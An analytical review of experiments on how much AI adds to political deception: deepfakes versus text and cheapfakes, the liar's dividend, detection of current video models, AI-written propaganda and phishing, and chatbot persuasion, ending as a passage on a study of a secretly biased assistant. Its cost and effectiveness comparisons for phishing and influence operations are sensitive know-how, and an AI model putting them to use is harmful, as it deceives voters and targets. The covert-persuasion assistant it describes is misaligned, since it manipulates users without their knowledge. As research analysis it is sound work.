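Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) also compared formats, in a more natural setting, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They made their own deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans a Facebook-style feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a comic sketch by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing extra.

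The video deceived 42 per cent of those who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people feel slightly worse about Warren than the other formats did, but the difference could be due to chance, and the video did no more damage than the attack advertisement. If the six groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 950 people, and chance alone could move the gap between two formats by four or five percentage points. So video may have been slightly more deceptive than text, but not by ten points.

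An operator who already deceives 42 per cent of readers with a paragraph of text has little need for a video. Lucas attributed the pattern to party loyalty, since people doubted a scandal more when it hurt their own side, whatever the form of the evidence.

### Evidence that deepfakes do more

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate with no special training or equipment to make political deepfakes quickly with tools he could find online. They then showed 443 people in Ireland a fabricated scandal about one of two politicians, Simon Harris or Mary Lou McDonald, as text, audio or video, alongside true stories. They asked participants whether they remembered the event and whether they would vote for the politician.

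*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 per cent of people who read the text said they remembered the invented event, compared with 14 per cent for the audio or video deepfakes and 25 per cent for the video that the student had made with a paid service. Taken alone, these numbers suggest that a few euros' worth of software quadruples the number of people misled.

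Murphy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the deepfakes were "not consistently more effective than simple text". They are cautious largely because the results varied between targets. According to Hedrih, the paid deepfake of Harris cut people's willingness to vote for him by 23 per cent, although the paper's own summary puts the largest fall at 20 per cent. The deepfakes of McDonald made no difference to voting. The audio clip of Harris cut willingness to vote for him by 31 per cent, more than the paid video did, so the harm did not grow with the realism of the pictures.

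The false memories are also hard to interpret. When the researchers asked people at the end which stories were fake, between 76 and 78 per cent picked out the fabricated one, and 33 per cent wrongly picked a true one as well. Some of those who "remembered" the scandal probably found it only vaguely familiar and recognised it as fake when asked directly. The groups were small, too. If the four versions had equal numbers of viewers, the gap between 6 and 14 per cent is about nine people.

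In an earlier experiment, Murphy told people about film remakes that did not exist, such as a new version of a well-known film with a different star. Nearly half claimed to remember the remakes coming out in cinemas, but deepfaked clips were no better than written descriptions at creating these false memories, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*.

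Hameleers, van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber studied how long the damage lasts in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Their 2021 experiment involved more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. American participants saw either a genuine speech by Nancy Pelosi or a deepfake in which she seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Dutch participants saw either a genuine video of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, or a deepfake in which he gave an extreme speech against immigrants.

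In both countries, viewers rated the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine clips but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that ratings fell most among the politician's supporters, since opponents' ratings had little room to drop. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. Fact-checks made people believe the clips even less but did not repair the reputations, and a warning beforehand with tips on spotting false news had almost no effect. American participants who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi after the second viewing, though they found it no more believable.

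The experiment had no text or cheapfake version, so it can't show how much the deepfake added. A fabricated quotation in print might have hurt Pelosi just as much for the same few days. The result about supporters implies that a fake does the most damage when it reaches the target's own side, whereas the Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016 went mainly to people who already agreed with them.

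*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020), an early experiment, has the same gap. The researchers made a leading Dutch Christian Democrat appear to joke about the crucifixion and showed either the deepfake or the original clip to 278 people in October 2019. Viewers of the deepfake thought less of the politician but no less of his party. Among the religious viewers most likely to be offended, opinions of the party fell too, though in a smaller subgroup than the researchers had expected. To produce five seconds of fake video, they had collected about 25 hours of footage of the politician and 12 hours of transcribed speech. Such clips are now far cheaper to make, but a false written quotation cost almost nothing then and still does.

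### Telling real speeches from invented ones

Fake video didn't do better partly because video gives viewers more evidence to judge. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 2,215 recruited participants, on how well people separate real political speeches from fabricated ones. In the first, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fake, in randomly chosen formats.

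People were right about 57 per cent of the transcripts, barely better than guessing. They were right about 64 per cent of silent videos, 81 per cent of audio clips and 86 per cent of videos with sound. A further 41,313 people who found the test online on their own were right about 43 per cent of transcripts and 83 per cent of videos with sound. Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said.

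A propagandist who invents a written quotation thus has an advantage over one who fakes a video of it, because text contains no odd lip movements or flat intonation. The advantage shrinks as deepfakes improve. In a later experiment, Groh and colleagues remade their deepfakes with the best methods of 2023. People still spotted 83 per cent of those with a voice actor's audio, but only 72 per cent of those with computer-generated speech. If better methods removed every clue in the picture and sound, viewers could judge only the words, and detection might fall towards the level for transcripts.

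What a speaker says still helps people tell whether a video is fake. In their second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news clips. Only 21 per cent correctly identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton made a mild point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 per cent identified one in which Trump announced his resignation before the election. The most believable fakes showed politicians saying things they might well have said, which does them little harm.

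An experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands also found a trade-off between credibility and damage. Viewers found a highly realistic deepfake of a prominent Democrat much more credible when its message was plausible, but the implausible message did the politician more damage. A forger therefore can't simply aim for maximum credibility. The more damaging version works partly like a rude cartoon, by associating a person with something unpleasant, which doesn't require realism.

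### Doubt about genuine recordings

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend". In the Brennan Center's summary of their theory, a politician who falsely calls a real recording AI-generated sounds more convincing as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become. This involves two separate claims, that fakes make people less certain of what they see and that guilty politicians can benefit from that uncertainty.

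Two researchers at Loughborough University tested the first claim with a video that BuzzFeed published in April 2018. In it, a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump before the video reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. The researchers showed 2,005 people in Britain either the full video or one of two cuts without the reveal, and asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. People who saw the cuts were no more likely to answer yes, but more of them were unsure. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. However, the experiment had no group that saw no video, and people who trust the news less may be quicker to say that they don't know. The evidence that uncertainty reduced trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that the cuts increased uncertainty.

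Barari and colleagues found that partisans doubted genuine clips without any prompting from a politician. Half of the Republicans, but only 20 per cent of the Democrats, believed a real recording in which Obama hinted to Russia's president at a deal after the election. For a real clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against Covid-19, the figures were 81 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats. These gaps are far larger than any difference between video and text in the Warren experiment. Deepfakes may not have caused this doubt, as people surely dismissed awkward news about their own party long before deepfakes existed.

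Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can benefit from calling real scandals fake. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving one of four former politicians, two from each party, who had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the response stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while the other blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally.

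When the scandal was reported as text, falsely denying it increased support for the politician. Pooled over four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with no response, and the appeal to supporters raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Support rose among independents and supporters of the other party as well as among the politician's own side. In the last experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36 and 35 per cent of those who read the two denials.

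In three of four tests with video, falsely calling the footage a deepfake brought the politician no measurable support. False denials did not reduce people's trust in the media in any of the experiments, but that trust was already low, as only 23 to 33 per cent of people in the control groups said they trusted the media.

AI may contribute little to this dividend. The gains were consistent for text stories, which a politician could call fake even if deepfakes didn't exist. In the third experiment, Schiff and colleagues also compared the misinformation claim with an apology and a plain denial. The claim beat the apology, but they say only that it did at least as well as the denial, so much of the benefit may come from denying the charge at all. AI ought to add most to denials of video, because it makes a formerly absurd excuse possible, but that excuse usually failed against video.

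One test, in November 2022, had the opposite result, with the appeal to supporters raising support by 0.14 standard deviations even against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest this may be because more people had heard of deepfakes by then. The share who had not fell from 22 per cent in the first experiment to 8 per cent. They also note that the survey came just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high, and used a different pool of participants. If awareness was the reason, the excuse may work better now, after four more years of improving fakes. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) regard the evidence on video as inconclusive and question the assumption that people readily believe what they see.

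Another experiment suggests that accusations can make people doubt video too. Franziska Marquart of the University of Copenhagen told people that an authentic video message was misinformation or disinformation, and questioned 788 of them in a second wave. The accusation lowered the video's credibility, and the effect lasted for three days. It did not change views on the policy the video discussed, and participants found the accusation of disinformation less credible than that of misinformation. The results are compatible with those of Schiff and colleagues, who measured support for a politician rather than doubt about a clip. Voters may well doubt a recording without becoming more supportive of the politician in it.

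### What laboratory comparisons miss

Most of these experiments used very few clips. Weikmann and colleagues tested one false claim, Murphy and colleagues two politicians, and Dobber and colleagues five seconds of manipulated speech. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, the share of viewers who detected a deepfake ranged from 21 to 89 per cent depending on the clip, a far larger gap than the typical difference between formats. An experiment with one deepfake and one cheapfake therefore can't separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the particular videos. Several experiments that agree despite using different material are more convincing than any one of them, although much of this agreement comes from overlapping teams in Amsterdam.

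Most of the targets in these experiments were famous. Viewers know how Pelosi talks and roughly what she believes, and many had settled opinions of her. They would know much less about a county council candidate, so a fake might do more damage, but so might a false quotation. Weikmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Dan (2025) in which cheapfakes and deepfakes both damaged a fictitious politician's reputation.

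Participants also had to watch, as in most laboratory work on persuasion, so the comparison doesn't measure how far each format would spread. If videos spread further than text on social media, a deepfake could deceive considerably more people than text even if both are equally deceptive per viewer. A miscaptioned video would have the same advantage, however, so the fair comparison for a deepfake is then with other video.

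A laboratory deepfake is also usually the researchers' first and only attempt. A propagandist who can produce a hundred versions cheaply may publish them all and see which gets the most response. The experiments measure the effect of an average fake, but an operation may rely on its most effective one. Nobody has tested whether selecting fakes this way favours AI over a good editor with an archive of real footage.

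### Experiments with current video models

The objection to these experiments that has gained the most force is that their tools are out of date. Weikmann and colleagues used a face app from 2023, and the Pelosi and Buma clips, from 2021, relied on voice actors and had small visual glitches. Several teams have now tested people on videos from current models, but most asked participants only whether a clip was real.

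For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. They described each clip in words and used seven recent video models to generate 2,420 matching fakes. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled silent five-second clips as real or fake in 232 sessions. The volunteers also judged older deepfakes, which replace or animate a face in existing footage.

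In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips of nature, films and historical scenes, half of them made with Google's Veo 3 and two other models. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged 22 clips.

The share of fakes that people catch means little without the share of genuine clips they wrongly call fake, because someone who called every clip fake would catch every deepfake. The gap between the two shares shows how well people can tell fake clips from genuine ones.

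| Material | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called fake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues: speeches with a voice actor's audio | 83% | 14% | 69 |
| Groh and colleagues: speeches with computer-generated audio | 72% | 14% | 58 |
| Shykula and colleagues: older face manipulation (CelebDF++) | 74.5% | 24.5% | 50 |
| Shykula and colleagues: current video models | 52.6% | 24.0% | 29 |
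| *Reality Perception Gap* | 44.5% | 33.1% | 11 |
| *Synthetic Realities*: clips generated from text | 43% | 36% | 7 |

The table can't be used to calculate a rate of decline because its rows come from different people and materials, and only Groh and colleagues used sound and famous speakers. But the two rows for Shykula and colleagues' older and current fakes are directly comparable because the same volunteers judged both, and the gap fell by more than 20 points between them. On average, people still do better than chance with the newest material, though sometimes only slightly.

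Detection rates vary a great deal by model. Volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' study caught 76.5 per cent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 47.5 per cent of those from Veo 3.1, but only 25.2 per cent of clips that Lightricks' LTX 2.3 had animated from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0 per cent of genuine clips fake, so in practice they could not tell the LTX clips from real footage. LTX is openly available, and the version used in the study took about three minutes per clip on one high-end chip. In *Synthetic Realities*, by contrast, people recognised 79 per cent of clips animated from an image but only 43 per cent of those generated from text. Detection apparently depends more on the model and subject than on the general method.

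The finding from earlier experiments that deepfakes are less credible than cheapfakes probably no longer holds. Better models remove the difference to the extent that glitches caused it. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) describes the mechanism that many researchers assume, in which small irregularities make a video harder to process and viewers take that difficulty as a sign of falsehood.

It is less clear that deepfakes would then overtake the cheaper methods by much. In the von der Leyen experiment, people rated the untouched clip with an honest caption 0.31 standard deviations more credible than the cheapfake and 0.26 more credible than the miscaptioned clip. A flawless deepfake of the same interview could be at most about as credible as the untouched clip, and would probably be less so, because its message would still be more surprising than what von der Leyen really said. Even a more credible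 deepfake might not change beliefs more, because the least credible video in the experiment changed them about as much as the others did.

Realism also can't make a politician's unexpected resignation plausible, persuade a partisan to accept a scandal about his own side, or supply a trusted source. It should help most with events for which no usable footage exists. A miscaptioned video of an explosion requires footage of a real explosion that looks right, and a cheapfake of a politician requires recordings that contain the right words. An operator who lacked such material once had to settle for text, but can now generate video. The Warren experiment suggests that this makes little difference for a damaging quotation from a politician, but a fabricated scene of violence may be different.

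Better fakes could matter more by making people doubt genuine video. Schiff and colleagues' most reassuring result was that politicians gained little by denying video, but this presumably depends on people believing that video is hard to fake. In *Reality Perception Gap*, viewers already called a third of real clips fake, though the question itself encouraged suspicion. Repeating the 2021 and 2022 experiments with people who know current video models would show whether politicians still gain little by denying video.

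*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) paired videos made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney on health, environmental and entertainment topics with human-made ones. It found that people who overrated their ability to spot AI video were more inclined to share. This is a correlation, and the study measured intention to share rather than actual sharing, but it suggests one way that realism could increase reach even if each viewer is no easier to persuade. None of the three detection studies compared its fakes with a cheapfake or a text version of the same claim, or asked what viewers believed afterwards, so there is still no direct test of whether a 2026 deepfake deceives people more than a false caption does.

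## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

As with deepfakes, the uplift from AI-written propaganda is its advantage over a low-tech version, in this case human-written propaganda. Researchers have compared AI with people in writing articles, writing phishing emails and holding conversations.

### Real propaganda against GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three articles on the subject of each. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style.

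The researchers summarized each original article in one statement, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Each participant said whether they agreed with four of the six statements without reading anything, and with the other two after reading an article on each.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
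| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles after a fluent English speaker edited the instructions | 46.4% |
| The same, counting only the best of three articles on each subject | 52.7% |

The original human-written articles raised agreement by 23 points and GPT-3's unedited articles raised it by 19.1, so an operator using the GPT-3 articles would need about 1.2 times as many readers to change the same number of minds. After someone removed the two useless articles, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An old model therefore came close to the human baseline, and the operator's gain from using it would have been lower costs.

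The last row of the table overstates how persuasive the AI articles were. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles, and some of those probably scored well by luck. A propagandist would have to test articles on real readers to make the same choice.

The human-written originals were also a modest baseline. They contained typing and grammar mistakes, and only 38.7 per cent of readers found them trustworthy. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on trustworthiness and writing style. The large effects are partly due to the topics, since few Americans had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall, and partly to people answering straight after reading. An article about a presidential candidate is unlikely to have a 23-point effect.

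Goldstein and his co-authors expected better models to produce propaganda at least as persuasive. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared that model's articles and chats with articles by professional writers. The AI was more persuasive than the human writers in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. These surveys used articles that a model wrote for the research, whereas *Generative propaganda* surveyed readers on articles that a real propaganda site published before and after it adopted AI.

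Tailoring a written message to its reader has added little to its persuasiveness. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) summarises an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 personal data about each reader and asked for a matching political message. The messages persuaded people, but no more than untailored ones did. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that telling readers a machine wrote a message did not make it less persuasive. An operator may still want to hide the use of AI to keep accounts from being removed, but not because readers would otherwise resist the argument.

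### Counting clicks instead of opinions

Phishing experiments give a firmer measure than surveys, because researchers can count how many people fall for a message instead of relying on what people say they believe. A phishing email poses as a genuine message to get the recipient to click a link or give away a password. Like an influence operation, phishing requires getting a stranger to trust a false message, though it targets accounts rather than public opinion.

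In 2023, people using expert rules still wrote much more effective phishing emails than GPT-4. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes a trial with 112 participants, in which 69 to 79 per cent clicked a link in emails that people had designed with a set of such rules, compared with 30 to 44 per cent for emails by GPT-4 and 19 to 28 per cent for ordinary phishing emails.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 university volunteers into four groups. In the control group, which received an ordinary scam email, 12 per cent clicked. The click rate was 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked.

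The AI emails drew no more clicks than those written by human experts. The paper describes the AI emails as 350 per cent better than the control, but the control was ordinary spam. Without the expert group, the experiment would have appeared to show a very large uplift from AI.

The experts, however, wrote only one email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, and sent it to all 25 or so people in their group. The AI wrote a separate email for each recipient, using information about that person's work. The experts' email did as well as the AI's individually researched ones, though it relied only on knowing that the recipients were students and researchers. A single email would not work on a list of people with nothing in common, so the AI's method should have an advantage there.

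The trial was also so small, with about 25 people in each group, that chance could hide a true difference of 25 percentage points in click rates between AI and expert emails. Click rates were probably high because the participants had signed up, provided their field of study and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial on about 9,000 employees of one university. Lateral phishing means sending the email from an account inside the victim's organisation. Emails written by a language model did about as well overall as emails written by communications professionals, and did better when they referred to current events at the university.

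The most informative comparison is in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), in which some 7,700 people received emails as part of a university's security training. Recipients had not volunteered for marketing emails, and click rates were far lower than in Heiding's trial. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9 per cent, whether a person or a model wrote them. The rate was 10.0 per cent for emails personalised by a model and 24.2 per cent for those personalised by a person.

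AI did not raise the click rate of generic emails. It more than doubled the click rate by making personalisation practical, but its personalised emails still had less than half the click rate of emails personalised by a person. Czybik and his co-authors used freely available models without special tuning, and regard their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

Human and AI-written emails differ much more in cost than in clicks. Heiding's team took about 34 minutes to research and write each personalised email by hand. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that comes to $8.50 an email, or about $35 per click at the human rate of 24.2 per cent. Czybik's automated emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. These figures combine two studies and an assumed wage, so they show only the rough scale of the difference. Automation makes more sense for an attacker targeting any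 thousand employees, but the 34 minutes of manual work is worthwhile when the target is a particular finance director.

Personalisation probably helps much more in these emails than in political messages because it makes the email seem genuine. An email about the recipient's own research looks like a message from a colleague, whereas mentioning a reader's age or party doesn't change a political argument. About 40 per cent of those who received AI emails in Heiding's trial mentioned the personal content as a reason for trusting the message.

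### Conversation

A person can write one article for a million readers but can hold only a few conversations at once. Low-tech operations therefore have no cheap way to argue with many people individually, so AI should add most to deception in one-on-one conversations.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to move them towards a set position, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A 10-point effect on this scale means that average agreement shifted by 10 points, not that 10 people in 100 changed sides.

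Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 per cent more for GPT-4.5. The published differences imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. An operator could match the conversations' total effect without a chatbot by getting a message read by one and a half times as many people.

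#### What made a chatbot more persuasive

Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, mattered more. Two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A weak actor might therefore not need the best model. However, the researchers trained the second model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far each participant's opinion moved.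 People running an influence operation can see likes and replies but seldom know whose opinion changed.

Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence also made it more persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some methods that psychologists recommend did worse than that basic instruction, including appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks sympathetic questions and exchanges personal stories. Personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point.

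The conversations with the most checkable claims were the most persuasive but also less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were mostly true. But when Hackenburg's team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

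False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies were not more compelling than the truth. A model that has to keep producing factual claims apparently runs short of accurate ones. For a propagandist, lying neither helps nor hurts persuasion within the conversation.

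#### Candidates instead of issues

A general election is a harder test of persuasion than a policy question. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In all three countries, the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less, with larger effects on candidate preference than researchers usually find for television-style advertisements.

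This appears to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero for ordinary campaigning. But voters in their field experiments could ignore a leaflet or close the door, whereas Lin's participants had agreed to a conversation and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Models arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters toward him, and models arguing for Harris moved Trump supporters toward her. If both sides had such chatbots and reached similar numbers of people, much of the effect would cancel out. An operation gains most where its opponents are not making their case, which may be more common in a neglected referendum or a local contest than in a presidential race.

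### AI against human talkers

These experiments show that chatbots persuade, but they don't compare chatbots with the people a troll farm could hire instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

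| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people from a survey panel | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Roughly the best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers, with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
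| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average. The advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters.

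That explanation also suggests that the human baseline was too low. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Staff in a real operation could paste paragraphs that a colleague had prepared, which would let them send more text without extra effort. This would probably narrow the gap, although prepared text can't answer an unexpected objection.

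Even if the gap closed entirely, labour would still limit a human operation. The median conversation took 14 minutes, so one person could manage about four an hour. At the £12 an hour the study paid ordinary panel members, each conversation costs £2.80 in wages, while a chatbot conversation cost Chen and colleagues about 5 cents to run. AI can therefore raise both the quantity and quality of conversations, which it did not do for articles or generic phishing emails.

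AI also had the advantage in raising money. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Claude raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some of the same researchers found that chatbots can get people to sign petitions too. They also found that a conversation's effect on attitudes does not predict its effect on actions, and that the fact-heavy style works less well for actions.

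#### The video baseline

Propagandists could also use video instead of conversation. Chen and colleagues compared the two in 2024 and 2025 with American participants. In their first experiment, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video moved it by 0.35. Whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI made no difference.

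Their second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements did 0.06 points better than the chatbot on the five-point scale, and no better or worse on the share of people who supported the policy.

Chatbots persuade better than people who type and about as well as good video. Chen's chatbots may have been less persuasive than they could have been, because their instructions drew on canvassing methods, such as building rapport and showing vulnerability, and Hackenburg's 2025 experiments found that kind of approach less effective than giving facts. The models were also older. A current model with fact-heavy instructions might persuade better than the teacher, but none of the experiments described here tested that. An operator who already has a persuasive video may gain little by replacing it with a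 chatbot.

### How long the effects lasted

Several teams questioned participants again later. The table gives the share of the first measured effect that remained.

| Experiment | Time since exposure | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: chatbot | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues: teacher's video | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
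| Lin and colleagues: candidate chatbots | more than a month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

The last two rows amount to 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for people, and the 0.4 could be due to chance. Neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

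Some effect survives for months, so participants probably weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Because the effect fades, the timing of an operation matters. Conversations a week before a vote would keep most of their effect, while those from the previous winter would have lost nearly all of it. A chatbot could repeat the conversation if the person came back.

The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, spoken conversations with the model shifted opinion 65 per cent as much as conversations with people, and that the AI's effect a week later was only 0.8 per cent. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

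### Few people accept an invitation to talk

Researchers paid the participants in all these conversation experiments. A participant who had agreed to chat about immigration was unlikely to leave after one message, and had no friend or rival campaign at hand to offer a counter-argument.

Chen and colleagues tried to recruit strangers through advertisements on Meta's platforms. One campaign invited people to talk to a chatbot. It cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, counting any in which the person typed at least one message. Another campaign offered $1 for taking part and reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.88 per cent) typed at least two messages.

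This allows a worked example with mostly real numbers. Immediately after the conversation, Chen's chatbot had raised the share of people who supported lower tuition fees by about 13 percentage points. Assume that it works equally well on the 73. The effect averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement is then:

**0.88% × 13 points = 0.11 points**

The comparison below is with the invented post from the first section, which moves opinion by 0.5 points among everyone who sees it.

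| Case, with 8,253 people reached | People who engage | Effect on each | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post (invented effect) | 8,253 | 0.5 points | 41 |
| Chatbot, measured uptake | 73 | 13 points | 9 |
| Chatbot, measured uptake, five weeks later | 73 | 5 points | 4 |
| Chatbot twice as persuasive | 73 | 26 points | 19 |
| Chatbot with 3.8% uptake | 317 | 13 points | 41 |

A conversation that is 26 times as effective per person as a post still changes less than a quarter as many minds when only 0.9 per cent of people take it up. Doubling its persuasive power would not close the gap, but raising uptake to 3.8 per cent would. An operator in this position should work on getting replies before improving the arguments.

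#### A second look at the cost per vote

Chen's team also estimated that each lasting change of opinion would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on unequal assumptions. The team assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that the video would keep only 1 per cent of its effect. That was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they had asked about the video, and the median was 14 per cent.

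Using the median estimate, the video's lasting effect is 0.7 points. At 5 cents per view, each change of opinion costs about $7, far less than with the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent of its effect, its cost per change of opinion would rise to between about $340 and $530. Nobody knows how much a chatbot's effect fades. It probably fades less than an advertisement's, because someone who types replies is paying attention. But the claim that chatbots are already cheaper depends on the most pessimistic estimate for video.

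An influence operation might find people to talk to more cheaply than a university that advertises, because its fake accounts can reply to people who are already arguing online. People who forecast swarms of AI agents expect roughly this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations. None of the experiments here measured how many people answer such accounts or how long they keep talking.

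### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

One way around the problem is to persuade people through a chatbot they already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant with web search and other standard features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. One group kept the ordinary assistant. Another got an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The last group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

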